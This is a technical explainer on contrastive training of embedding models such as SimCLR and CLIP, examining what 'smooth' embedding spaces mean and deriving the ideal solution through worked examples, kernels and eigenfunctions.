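# Smoothness of Embedding Spaces Learned by Contrastive Training

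## What contrastive training is, and four meanings of a smooth embedding

Contrastive training teaches a neural network, called the encoder, to turn images, texts or other data into vectors, called embeddings. It adjusts the encoder so that positive pairs (two inputs that count as matching) get similar embeddings and negative pairs (two that count as mismatched) get dissimilar ones. *Contrastive Representation Learning* (Le-Khac, Healy and Smeaton, 2020) describes this as learning by comparing, which requires a rule for which inputs are alike but no label for each input. The embeddings can then be used for search, clustering and classification. The method is still current. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model trained with a contrastive loss, among others, to place text, images, audio and video in one space.

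Users of such embeddings often want the space to be smooth, so that nearby inputs get nearby outputs. Le-Khac and colleagues list local smoothness among the properties of a good representation. The claim that contrastive training produces a smooth space goes back at least to *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping* (Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun, 2006), which describes its learned mapping as "in some sense 'smooth'". A common explanation attributes the smoothness to the negative pairs. Whether this is right depends on what the loss does and on what "smooth" means.

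### Where the pairs come from

For images alone, the standard recipe is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. It takes a batch of N photographs and makes two randomly altered copies, or augmentations, of each by cropping the photograph and enlarging the crop to full size, distorting the colours, and blurring the result. The two copies of one photograph form a positive pair. For each copy, the 2(N−1) copies of the other photographs in the batch all serve as negatives, without any selection. At the largest batch size the team tried, each copy had 16,382 negatives.

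CLIP takes its pairs from the web instead. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with their accompanying text, and trained an image encoder and a text encoder to share one space. A photograph and its caption form a positive pair, and the same photograph with any other caption in the batch forms a negative pair. The only augmentation is a random square crop.

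A random negative is sometimes a false negative, meaning that the pair actually matches. If a batch holds two photographs of dogs, training treats each photograph as a mismatch for the other's caption, even if that caption fits. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, call the assumption that other captions are unrelated "noisy and imperfect". The 2026 Google model removes false negatives only when two queries or two targets are exact duplicates, so training still pushes apart two different dog photographs with different captions.

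### The loss, with numbers

The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Scaling to length 1 also puts every embedding on the surface of a sphere, usually one with hundreds of dimensions.

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, gave the standard loss its name, InfoNCE. It turns training into a multiple-choice question: out of N candidates, which is the true partner? Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between input $i$ and candidate $j$, with candidate $i$ the true partner. In the form now common, the loss for input $i$ is

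$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The fraction is a softmax, which converts the N similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss first divides every similarity by the temperature $\tau$, and a low temperature concentrates the push on the most similar negatives.

CLIP poses the question in both directions, from image to caption and from caption to image, and averages:

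$$L = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} - \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. Radford and colleagues learned the temperature $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07. They capped $1/\tau$ at 100, so $\tau$ could not fall below 0.01. They needed this cap to keep training stable. With their batch of 32,768 pairs, each step pulls the true pairs together and pushes more than a billion wrong pairs apart.

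Zhai and colleagues propose SigLIP's sigmoid loss as a simpler alternative. It adds a learned bias to the scaled similarity of each of the N² pairings in a batch and treats each pairing as a separate yes-or-no decision, so the similarities are no longer normalized by a shared total. The loss still pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart.

Take a batch of three photographs with their captions, a dog, a cat and a mug, and suppose that partway through training the cosine similarities are these:

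| | dog caption | cat caption | mug caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| cat photo | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| mug photo | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

A temperature of 0.1 multiplies every similarity by ten, so the dog photo's row becomes 3, 2 and 0. The exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1.00, which sum to 28.47, so the true caption's probability is 20.09/28.47 = 0.705. The loss for this row is −log 0.705 = 0.349. The cat and mug rows give 0.170 and 0.047, for an average of 0.189 across the three rows. The columns, which go from caption to photo, give 0.266, 0.226 and 0.047, for an average of 0.180. The batch loss is the mean of the two averages, 0.184.

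With the same numbers, the gradient formula that Chen and colleagues list gives the weight of each pull and push on the dog photo's embedding, leaving out a common factor of $1/\tau$. The photo's row pulls the embedding toward the dog caption with weight 1 − 0.705 = 0.295. It pushes the embedding away from the cat caption with weight 0.259 and from the mug caption with weight 0.035. The cat caption, which is more dog-like than the mug caption, accounts for 88 per cent of the push.

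### Collapse

Without the push, training has a trivial way out. Since the logarithm of a fraction splits in two, the loss for each input is the sum of a pull term and a push term:

$$\ell_i = -\frac{s_{ii}}{\tau} + \log \sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}$$

In the example batch, the pull term averages −3.50 and the push term 3.68. If all six inputs have the same embedding, every similarity becomes 1. The pull term then drops to −10, its best possible value, but the push term rises to 11.10. The total is 1.10, or log 3, which is the loss from guessing at random among three candidates. This useless solution is called collapse. Hadsell and colleagues had already made this point for an older loss, in which dissimilar pairs repel each other only within a fixed distance. They noted that minimising only the distance between similar pairs usually produces a constant output.

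A collapsed encoder is also perfectly smooth, if smooth means that small changes of input cause small changes of output, because its output never changes. The push rules out this encoder, so it cannot be what makes an encoder smooth in this sense. Any contribution the push makes to smoothness must come from how the encoder arranges inputs once they have to be spread out.

### The common explanation

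The explanation runs as follows.

1. The push makes collapse costly, so the embeddings have to spread out.
2. Spreading out as far as they can, they fill the sphere.
3. Room on the sphere is limited, so every embedding ends up with neighbours, and these neighbours are similar inputs.
4. Similar inputs therefore have nearby embeddings, and the space is smooth.

The arithmetic above confirms the claim about collapse. The claim that the embeddings then fill the sphere is roughly right in theory. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, observe that pushing all embeddings away from each other should intuitively spread them roughly evenly, and they prove a version of this for unlimited negatives. Facebook AI's *Understanding Dimensional Collapse* starts from the same expectation but reports that, in practice,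 a trained SimCLR model left about 30 directions of its embedding space empty.

The argument fails where it claims that the neighbours are similar inputs. Crowding guarantees that each embedding has neighbours, but it doesn't determine which inputs they are. (Even the crowding is doubtful in a large space. The Google model's embeddings have 768 dimensions. On an evenly covered sphere in that many dimensions, two random points have a cosine similarity of 0, give or take 0.04, so almost all pairs are nearly at right angles.) Mark acknowledges in *Notes on contrastive learning*, a personal blog post that retells the usual story, that the push alone yields a spread-out cloud of meaningless positions, which "may as well be a hash function". A hash function scatters inputs so thoroughly that two nearly identical files get unrelated codes.

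The pull partly fixes this by gathering the augmented copies of each photograph in one place, but it does not determine which photographs lie next to each other. Suppose a SimCLR encoder has placed the copies of a dog photograph beside those of a cat, with the copies of a mug far away. If we swap the dog's embeddings with the mug's, copy by copy, the mug will lie next to the cat. As long as no copy of one photograph is also a copy of another, the average loss stays the same, because every positive pair is as close as before and the cloud of embeddings has the same shape.

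Closing the gap requires another assumption. It could be about the pairs, for instance that augmented copies of different dogs overlap enough to link them, or about the encoder, whose architecture and training may make some arrangements much easier to reach than others. In either case, the smoothness would come partly from something other than the push.

### Four things "smooth" can mean

*Input smoothness* means that a small change in pixels or characters causes only a small change in the embedding. For example, brightening a photograph by one per cent or misspelling a word in a caption should hardly change the vector.

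*Pair smoothness* means that the embedding changes little between inputs that are likely to form a positive pair. For example, SimCLR can treat two crops from opposite corners of a street scene as a positive pair even if they share no pixels. Wang and Isola's alignment measure, the average distance between positive pairs, measures this kind of smoothness directly. An early experiment by Hadsell and colleagues shows how much it can differ from closeness in pixels. They took handwritten 4s and 9s, added copies shifted sideways by 3 or 6 pixels in each direction, and trained two maps, both of which pushed negative pairs apart. When only the nearest images in pixel distance counted as positive pairs, the learned map formed five separate clusters, one for each position. When they also paired each digit with its shifted copies, the map placed the shifted versions of a character close together.

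*Graded order* means that distances between embeddings rise with differences in some real quantity. With portraits of one person at 20, 30 and 60, the embedding at 20 should lie closer to the one at 30 than to the one at 60. In a simpler run on the digits, without shifts, the map arranged the 4s and 9s mainly by their slant. InfoNCE does not explicitly require such an order. Sobal, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) point out in *X-Sample Contrastive Loss* that its target is all-or-nothing. A photograph of a dog should resemble another dog closely, a cat somewhat and a mug hardly at all, but the standard loss labels all three "different".

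*Meaningful in-between points* means that vectors on a path between two embeddings correspond to plausible intermediate inputs. For example, the point halfway between the embeddings of a closed door and an open one should correspond to a partly open door. The path has to follow the sphere, because the straight midpoint of two unit vectors with cosine similarity 0.2 has length 0.77 and must be rescaled to length 1 before it can be compared with real embeddings. This is the most demanding of the four meanings because it concerns points that may not be near the embedding of any training input.

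"Smooth" can also mean that the embeddings cover the space evenly. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) calls the sentence space of the language model BERT "non-smooth" in this sense and proposes a transformation that evens out the embeddings. Wang and Isola call even coverage uniformity. It does not measure which inputs have nearby embeddings, and the hash function in Mark's post would score very well on it.

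### Why plain continuity settles nothing

A function is continuous if a small enough change in input keeps the change in output below any chosen limit. Image encoders are continuous even before training, because convolutions, matrix multiplications, activation functions and attention layers are all continuous in their inputs, and a chain of continuous functions is continuous whatever the weights. *Visual Language Hypothesis* (Li, 2025) also starts from this continuity and describes contrastive training as a continuous deformation that reshapes distances. Continuity can fail only in the final step, which scales the embedding to length 1. The zero vector has no direction, so the scaling is undefined there, and near zero a tiny change can move the embedding to the opposite side of the sphere.

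The informative quantity is the rate of change. The Lipschitz constant of an encoder $f$ is the smallest number $K$ for which

$$\|f(u)-f(v)\| \le K\,\|u-v\|$$

holds for all inputs $u$ and $v$. In words, it is the largest ratio of output change to input change, and a small constant means high input smoothness. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, review the rules for computing it. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so twelve layers that can each double a difference can together multiply it by up to 4,096. Attention, the operation at the core of transformer networks, has no finite constant over all conceivable inputs, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. Pixel values have a ceiling, though, and Castin,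 Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that on any bounded set of inputs the constant of self-attention grows no faster than the square root of the number of input tokens, up to a fixed factor. An image encoder therefore has some finite constant, provided its output stays clear of zero before scaling. It may be 2 or it may be 2 million, and continuity is equally satisfied by both.

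CLIP's text encoder takes a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 49,152 word pieces. Because these inputs are discrete, every function of captions is continuous, even a hash function. Smoothness is therefore a useful property for text only after we choose a way to measure the distance between captions. If we count changed characters, "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a car" are close neighbours, but they are not if we ask people how similar the two are in meaning. An encoder can be smooth under one of these distances and not under the other.

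A slow rate of change can also conflict with filling the sphere well. Wang and Isola take their optimum over all measurable functions, including wildly discontinuous ones, and they note that perfect uniformity can be out of reach when the data have fewer dimensions than the sphere. *LoCA* (2026) analyzes an extreme case, in which encoders learn to turn a latitude and longitude into an embedding by contrastive training against satellite images. The input has two dimensions and the sphere has 255. An encoder with a finite Lipschitz constant maps the Earth's surface onto a set of at most two dimensions, so it cannot fill the sphere, just as a sheet of paper cannot fill a room. If such an encoder matches its positive pairs perfectly, its loss stays strictly above the theoretical minimum.

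Such an encoder can fold the sheet back and forth so that it passes through more of the room, but the embedding then varies more sharply across the map. In *LoCA*'s measurements, joint contrastive training from scratch, with the push included, produced embeddings that effectively used 8 of 256 directions. Fitting the location encoder to a frozen, already trained image encoder raised that number to 89.

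## Theory of the ideal solution: which inputs end up close together

The ideal solution is the encoder with the lowest loss when training data is unlimited and the encoder can be any function from inputs to points on the sphere. Studying it separates the effects of the loss from those of a particular network architecture. Wang and Isola's theorem describes how the ideal embeddings are distributed over the sphere as a whole. To determine which inputs end up close together, we need a second result, about the probability that two inputs form a positive pair.

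### Alignment and uniformity as a theorem

Take an input $x$ with its true partner $y$ and $M$ random negatives $x_1, \dots, x_M$. In this notation, the sum of pull and push from the previous section is

$$\ell = -\frac{f(x)\cdot f(y)}{\tau} + \log\Big(e^{f(x)\cdot f(y)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_i)/\tau}\Big)$$

More candidates make the multiple-choice question harder for any encoder, so the loss grows like $\log M$. Subtracting $\log M$ amounts to dividing everything inside the logarithm by $M$. The partner's own term is then at most $e^{1/\tau}/M$, which vanishes as $M$ grows. The rest is an average of $M$ independent random terms, and by the law of large numbers it approaches its expected value. In this way Wang and Isola arrive at the limit

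$$L = -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)\cdot f(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x'}\, e^{f(x)\cdot f(x')/\tau}\Big]$$

where $(x,y)$ is a random positive pair and $x'$ is an independent random input.

The first term pulls positive pairs together. For unit vectors, $\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\,u\cdot v$, so this term is lowest exactly when the two inputs in every positive pair have the same embedding, which Wang and Isola call perfect alignment. The second term pushes embeddings apart. If some encoder spreads the data perfectly evenly over the sphere, this term is lowest for exactly the encoders that do so.

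The proof of the claim about the push also explains why the embeddings spread out. The crowding at a point $u$ is the average of $e^{u\cdot v/\tau}$ over all embeddings $v$. At an optimum, the crowding must be the same at almost every point that holds embeddings, because otherwise a small shift of embeddings from one place to another would lower the loss. With constant crowding, the logarithm can move outside the outer average, and the task becomes minimising the average of $e^{-\|u-v\|^2/2\tau}$ over all pairs of embeddings, which only the even distribution does. Without the exponential, the push would average plain dot products, and any distribution centred on the origin would be optimal, including one with half the embeddings at one pole and half at the opposite pole.

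Wang and Isola prove that the gap between the loss with $M$ negatives and its limit shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{M}$, but their bound depends heavily on the temperature $\tau$ because it includes the term $e^{2/\tau}/M$. With $\tau = 0.5$ and SimCLR's 16,382 negatives, this term is 0.003. With CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07 and batch of 32,768, it is about 78 million, which makes the bound useless because the gap cannot exceed roughly 29. The limit may still describe CLIP well, but the proof does not show that it does. A separate theorem in the same paper is somewhat reassuring. It shows that encoders with perfect alignment and perfect uniformity, where they exist, are also the exact optimum with a single negative.

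The theorem is still in everyday use. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Gaussianization*, restate it as an exact account of how far an encoder is from the ideal:

$$L - L_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2 + (\text{excess from uneven coverage})$$

Neither part can be negative, and the second is zero only when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly. The second part depends only on how the embeddings are distributed on the sphere, not on which input has which embedding.

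### When the two goals conflict

Perfect alignment and perfect uniformity are often incompatible. Wang and Isola point out that this happens whenever the positive pairs are augmentations of a finite set of photographs. Perfect alignment maps all augmentations of a photograph to a single point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere evenly.

Overlapping augmentations make the conflict worse. Suppose a tight crop of one photograph of grass is identical to a crop of a second photograph, which also shares a crop with a third. Perfect alignment requires all crops of a photograph to have the same embedding, so all three photographs must share one embedding. If such chains link the whole dataset, the only perfectly aligned encoder is a collapsed one, which maps every image to the same point.

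The ideal encoder for such data has to keep some positive pairs apart, and the best ones to separate are those that rarely occur. This compromise determines which inputs end up close together, and we need the probability of each pair to describe it.

### One optimum for several losses

Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Can Find an Optimal Basis for Approximately View-Invariant Functions*, show that three contrastive losses share one optimum. It is the ratio

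$$K(a,b) = \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the probability of drawing $a$ and $b$ as a positive pair and $p(a)$ is the probability of drawing $a$ at all. A ratio of 1 means that the two inputs meet as a positive pair exactly as often as they would by chance. A ratio of 1,000 means that they meet a thousand times as often, and 0 means that they never do.

For InfoNCE, the ratio follows from Bayes' rule. Given an input $a$ and candidates $b_1, \dots, b_N$, one candidate comes from the distribution of true partners, $p(b \mid a)$, and the others come from the general distribution $p(b)$. The probability that candidate $j$ is the partner is therefore

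$$P(j) = \frac{K(a,b_j)}{\sum_{k} K(a,b_k)}$$

The InfoNCE softmax has the same form, with $e^{s(a,b)/\tau}$ in place of $K(a,b)$. A logarithmic loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so at the optimum $e^{s(a,b)/\tau}$ is proportional to $K(a,b)$. The factor of proportionality could depend on $a$, but because similarity is symmetric, it must be the same for any two inputs connected by a chain of positive pairs.

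The logistic loss, a variant of which SigLIP uses, trains a model to classify each pair as positive or negative. It is minimized when the model predicts the true odds that a pair is positive. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) shows that the logarithm of these odds is $\log K(a,b)$ plus a constant that depends on the share of positive pairs. SigLIP's learned bias can absorb that constant.

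The third loss is the spectral contrastive loss, which comes from HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*. It has no exponential, no logarithm and no temperature:

$$L_{\text{spec}} = -2\,\mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\ \text{positive}}\big[f(a)\cdot f(b)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{a,b\ \text{independent}}\big[(f(a)\cdot f(b))^2\big]$$

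If a pair $(a,b)$ has dot product $k$, it contributes $-2\,p(a,b)\,k + p(a)\,p(b)\,k^2$ to the loss. This contribution is lowest at $k = p(a,b)/(p(a)p(b))$, so that ratio is the ideal dot product.

Johnson and colleagues call this ratio the positive-pair kernel. A kernel is a measure of similarity that equals a dot product between some list of features of one input and the same list for the other. Here the features have a simple meaning. If $z$ runs over the original photographs, then

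$$K(a,b) = \sum_z \frac{p(z\mid a)\,p(z\mid b)}{p(z)}$$

so two crops are similar to the extent that the same photographs could have produced both. Nothing in the formula refers to distance in pixels. Two crops without a common pixel can have a high ratio, while two almost identical crops that never come from the same photograph have a ratio of 0.

Contrastive losses with a shared optimum can still produce different embeddings. With the spectral loss, the dot product matches the ratio. With InfoNCE, it matches the logarithm of the ratio, multiplied by the temperature and shifted by a constant. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove for a small finite model that, given enough data, learners with different contrastive losses produce the same order of distances but not the same distances. They confirmed the main predictions in that model, but results from trained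 networks outside the theorem's assumptions contradicted several of them.

### Functions that vary slowly along chains of positive pairs

The kernel gives a similarity for every pair of inputs, but an encoder needs coordinates. Johnson and colleagues obtain them from a random walk. Start at an input $a$, jump to a random positive partner of $a$, then to a random partner of that one, and so on. A function $f_i$ that assigns one number to each input is an eigenfunction of this walk if a single jump multiplies its expected value by a constant:

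$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_i(b) \mid a\big] = \lambda_i\, f_i(a)$$

The constant $\lambda_i$, called the eigenvalue, lies between 0 and 1. Scale $f_i$ so that its average square is 1. Then $\mathbb{E}[f_i(a)f_i(b)] = \lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}[f_i(a)^2] = \lambda_i$ over positive pairs, and expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i(a)-f_i(b))^2\big] = 1 + 1 - 2\lambda_i = 2 - 2\lambda_i$$

A function with an eigenvalue near 1 therefore hardly changes from partner to partner, while one with an eigenvalue near 0 changes as much as it would between random inputs. The constant function always has eigenvalue 1. In order of decreasing eigenvalue, each later eigenfunction varies most slowly along the walk among the functions uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

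The kernel is a weighted sum of products of these functions, $K(a,b) = \sum_i \lambda_i f_i(a) f_i(b)$. An encoder with only $d$ dimensions cannot reproduce the whole sum, and keeping the $d$ terms with the largest eigenvalues minimizes the spectral loss. HaoChen and colleagues prove that the optimum of their loss recovers, up to a linear transformation, the top eigenvectors of a graph that links augmentations of the same photograph. (Their eigenvectors are Johnson and colleagues' eigenfunctions rescaled by the square root of each input's probability.) The loss thus yields the slow functions directly. With InfoNCE, Johnson and colleagues have to extract them by applying principal component analysis to the learned similarities.

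Johnson and colleagues prove that, among all sets of $d$ functions, the top $d$ eigenfunctions change least between positive partners, as measured by the fastest-varying combination of the functions in each set. This is the strongest sense in which contrastive training favors a smooth embedding, and it concerns pair smoothness. The top eigenfunctions also give the smallest worst-case squared error of any $d$ functions when someone uses a linear formula to predict a label from the embedding and knows only that the label changes little between positive partners.

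The push term of the spectral loss equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix $\mathbb{E}[f(a)f(a)^{\mathsf T}]$, which records how far the embeddings extend in each direction and how the coordinates correlate. This term discourages the encoder from repeating the same direction in several coordinates. Only the pull term depends on which inputs are partners, and it selects slow functions from all the sets of coordinates that are equally spread out.

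HaoChen and colleagues use the same picture to explain why classes form. Two French bulldogs may look very different, but a series of intermediate bulldogs, each close to the next, can connect them. If such chains are common within a class and rare between classes, the slow functions are nearly constant on each class and change between classes. A linear classifier can then separate the classes if the embedding has more dimensions than the data has disconnected groups. HaoChen and colleagues assume that the data contains these chains and don't prove it.

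To test whether training finds the eigenfunctions, Johnson and colleagues built two tasks for which they could compute the exact kernel. In one, the inputs are points on a grid, and two points form a positive pair if they come from the same rectangular region. In the other, the inputs are handwritten digits that the team shifted, rotated and reduced to a random sample of pixels. With enough tuning, several losses and several forms of similarity recovered good approximations. The predicted relation between $\lambda$ and the change across positive pairs held closely in trained networks but not in untrained ones.

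Recovery was worse under some ordinary conditions, including when the output had fewer dimensions and when the learned similarity lacked an adjustable offset, as in SimCLR. Weaker augmentation of the digits also reduced the number of eigenfunctions the team could recover. Weak augmentation makes partners nearly identical, so many eigenvalues are close to 1 and the slowest functions become hard to tell apart. Part of this problem also appeared when the team used the exact kernel, so the networks don't cause all of it.

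### Eight positions on a ring

In a small example, eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, lie on a ring. An original sits between every two neighbouring positions, and augmenting it gives one of those two positions, each with probability 1/2. To make a positive pair, we choose an original at random and augment it twice.

A partner of position 3 is then position 3 itself with probability 1/2, and position 2 or 4 with probability 1/4 each. All positions are equally common, so the kernel is 4 for a position with itself, 2 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs.

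The eigenfunctions of a walk on a ring are waves. A wave that completes $m$ cycles around the ring has the eigenvalue

$$\lambda_m = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\frac{2\pi m}{8}$$

This gives 1 for the constant function, 0.854 for one cycle, 0.5 for two, 0.146 for three and 0 for four. The values for one, two and three cycles each occur twice, once for a sine and once for a cosine. The slowest non-constant functions are the sine and cosine with one cycle. Using them as the two coordinates puts position $j$ on a circle at an angle of $45j$ degrees, so the eight positions appear in their original order.

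If we triple every angle, position $j$ lands at $135j$ degrees. Since 3 and 8 have no common factor, each of the same eight points on the circle still receives one position. But their order around the circle becomes 0, 3, 6, 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, and neighbours on the ring are now 135 degrees apart.

Half of the positive pairs consist of the same position twice and have distance 0. The other half are neighbours, with squared distance $2 - 2\cos 45° = 0.586$ in the ordered layout and $2 - 2\cos 135° = 3.414$ in the tripled one. The mean squared distance between positive partners is therefore 0.293 and 1.707 respectively, which equals $2 - 2\lambda$ for the waves with one and three cycles. The table gives the large-batch loss at a temperature of 0.5, along with the loss of a collapsed encoder.

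| Layout | Mean squared distance of partners | Pull term | Push term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 0.293 | −1.707 | 0.824 | −0.883 |
| Angles tripled | 1.707 | −0.293 | 0.824 | 0.531 |
| Collapsed | 0 | −2.000 | 2.000 | 0 |

The push term depends only on which points of the circle hold embeddings, so it is the same for all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight positions to these eight points, including the first two layouts. The pull term is lowest for only 16 of these assignments, the rotations and reflections of the original order. The tripled layout does even worse than collapse, although it spreads its embeddings as well as the ordered one.

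The push spreads the embeddings out, but their order comes from the pull and from the overlap between originals. The common explanation wrongly attributes this order to the push. If there were only four originals, each yielding its own separate pair of positions, no chain would connect the pairs. The eigenvalue 1 would then occur four times, and the theory would not favour any arrangement of the four groups over another. This was the case for the dog, cat and mug photographs in the previous section, whose augmented copies never coincided.

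The ring also shows how graded order can arise when an embedding has too few dimensions to reproduce the kernel. With three dimensions, the optimum of the spectral loss uses one for the constant function and two for the circle. The dot product of two positions is then 2.71 if they coincide and falls to 2.21, 1.00, −0.21 and −0.71 as they move one, two, three and four steps apart, so distance in the embedding grows steadily with distance on the ring. With seven dimensions, the embedding can match the kernel exactly, and the dot products are 4, 2, 0, 0 and 0. Positions two steps apart are then as distant as positions on opposite sides, because the exact optimum reflects only which positions can be partners.

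### CLIP: images with similar captions

CLIP's loss contains no term for two images. Even so, its ideal solution determines how images lie relative to each other.

Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$ and $g(t)$ for the embedding of text $t$. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, start from the known result that CLIP's two-way loss is lowest when the scaled similarity equals the logarithm of the familiar ratio, up to one constant:

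$$\frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)} + C = \log p(t\mid x) - \log p(t) + C$$

Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability that an image like $x$ comes with the text $t$ in the training data. Now write the same equation for a second image $x'$ and subtract it from the first. The terms $\log p(t)$ and $C$ cancel, leaving, for every text $t$,

$$\big(f(x)-f(x')\big)\cdot g(t) = \tau\,\big[\log p(t\mid x) - \log p(t\mid x')\big]$$

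The left side measures the difference between the two image embeddings along the direction of one text. The right side compares how likely that text is as a caption for each image. If each caption is as likely for one image as for the other, the right side is zero for all texts, and the image embeddings cannot differ along any text direction. Two photographs of the Eiffel Tower from opposite sides should therefore lie close together, while two nearly identical X-rays should lie apart if their captions usually name different diagnoses.

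The temperature $\tau$ determines how much two similarities must differ to represent a given ratio of probabilities. Suppose a caption is ten times as likely for one image as for another. At $\tau = 0.01$, the minimum in CLIP, the images' similarities to the caption differ by only $0.01 \times \log 10 = 0.023$. At $\tau = 0.07$, they differ by 0.16. CLIP can therefore place two images at nearly the same angle to a caption even when the caption is much more likely for one of them.

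Conversely, the distance between two image embeddings limits how much the images' caption probabilities can differ. Because text embeddings have length 1, the left side is at most this distance, so no caption's probability can differ between the images by more than a factor of $e^{\|f(x)-f(x')\|/\tau}$. This bound is weak at low temperatures. With $\tau = 0.01$ and a distance of 0.1, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.995, the factor is about 22,000. This worst case requires a text embedding that points exactly along the difference between the image embeddings. For a text embedding in a random direction in 512 dimensions, the factor would typically be about 1.6.

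An average over captions is more informative than the worst case. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, consider the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the captions of one image and those of another. For nearby images it is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\tau^2}\,\big(f(x)-f(x')\big)^{\mathsf T}\, G\, \big(f(x)-f(x')\big)$$

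where $G$ is the covariance matrix of the text embeddings. A difference between two images counts for a lot in directions where the texts vary widely and for little where they hardly vary. Ordinary cosine similarity weights all directions equally, so it matches the difference in captions only approximately.

As on the ring, the push has a limited role here. It makes CLIP lower the similarity between an image and the captions that rarely accompany it, and the training data determines which captions those are. If we shuffled the captions at random before training, the batches would contain just as many negative pairs, but every ratio would be close to 1 and the images' positions would carry no information about their content.

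### What the derivation for CLIP requires

The derivation assumes that the embeddings have enough dimensions for their dot products to reproduce the logarithm of the ratio for every image-text pair. For $N$ images and $N$ texts, these logarithms form an $N \times N$ table. Uesaka and colleagues note that $d$-dimensional embeddings plus a constant can produce only tables of rank $d+1$ or less, meaning that at most $d+1$ rows are linearly independent. An exact fit would take about as many dimensions as there are distinct things in the data, which they consider infeasible. If the scaled similarities miss their ideal values by at most $\Delta$, the formula for the difference between two images is off by at most $2\tau\Delta$.

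Uesaka and colleagues also tried to relax the limit on rank. They trained a model that represents each input by a weighted set of points and compares these sets with a partly nonlinear similarity, which in theory can approximate the ideal ratio as closely as desired. After training on 3 million image–text pairs, a linear classifier on its embeddings reached an average accuracy of 68.2 per cent across 13 benchmarks, compared with 67.4 per cent for the same design with an ordinary dot product. When images were classified by matching them to captions such as "a photo of a dog", the nonlinear version reached 27.0 per cent and the dot product 27.3 per cent. The limit on rank is real, but it seems to have made little difference to accuracy at this scale. The ring also suggests that a shortage of dimensions can help.

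*Text vectors that span the space.* The formula constrains image embeddings only along text directions. If all the texts lay in a flat slice of the space, two images with identical caption probabilities could still differ at right angles to that slice without affecting the loss. A weaker form of the problem arises when the texts barely extend in some directions. For unit text vectors, the average squared components along $d$ orthogonal directions sum to 1, so at least one is no more than $1/d$. Small errors in the fit can then correspond to large differences between image embeddings. Measurements of the "modality gap", the separation between image and text embeddings, show that real joint spaces are far from evenly filled.

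If the temperature is learned, the contrastive loss may have no minimum. *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (Gui, Ma and Ma, 2025) shows that if two continuous inputs determine the same shared quantity exactly, an encoder can align them perfectly and lower the loss without limit by reducing the temperature toward zero. In the paper's simulation, two 20-dimensional inputs had two coordinates in common, and the networks had three output dimensions. During training, the temperature fell toward zero, and the embeddings settled on a two-dimensional surface instead of filling all three dimensions. The paper proves that the ideal embedding has exactly as many intrinsic dimensions as the information the two inputs share. Wang and Isola's description of embeddings spread evenly over the sphere is therefore right only if the sphere's dimension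 fits the data.

Real captions are less exact than these simulated inputs, since many captions suit one image. CLIP also caps $1/\tau$, which prevents the temperature from reaching zero. Uchiyama and colleagues report that CLIP's learned $1/\tau$ is almost 100, close to the cap, which is at least consistent with training steadily favoring lower temperatures.

Some theorists doubt that trained encoders approximate the ratio at all. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) argues that good representations do not need to capture its logarithm, known as pointwise mutual information. It points out that closer approximations of mutual information do not appear to give better representations, and that some methods without negative pairs outperform InfoNCE despite having no obvious connection to the ratio. This challenges the ratio as an explanation of why embeddings are useful.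 The calculation of the optimum still holds, but a successful encoder may not be near that optimum.

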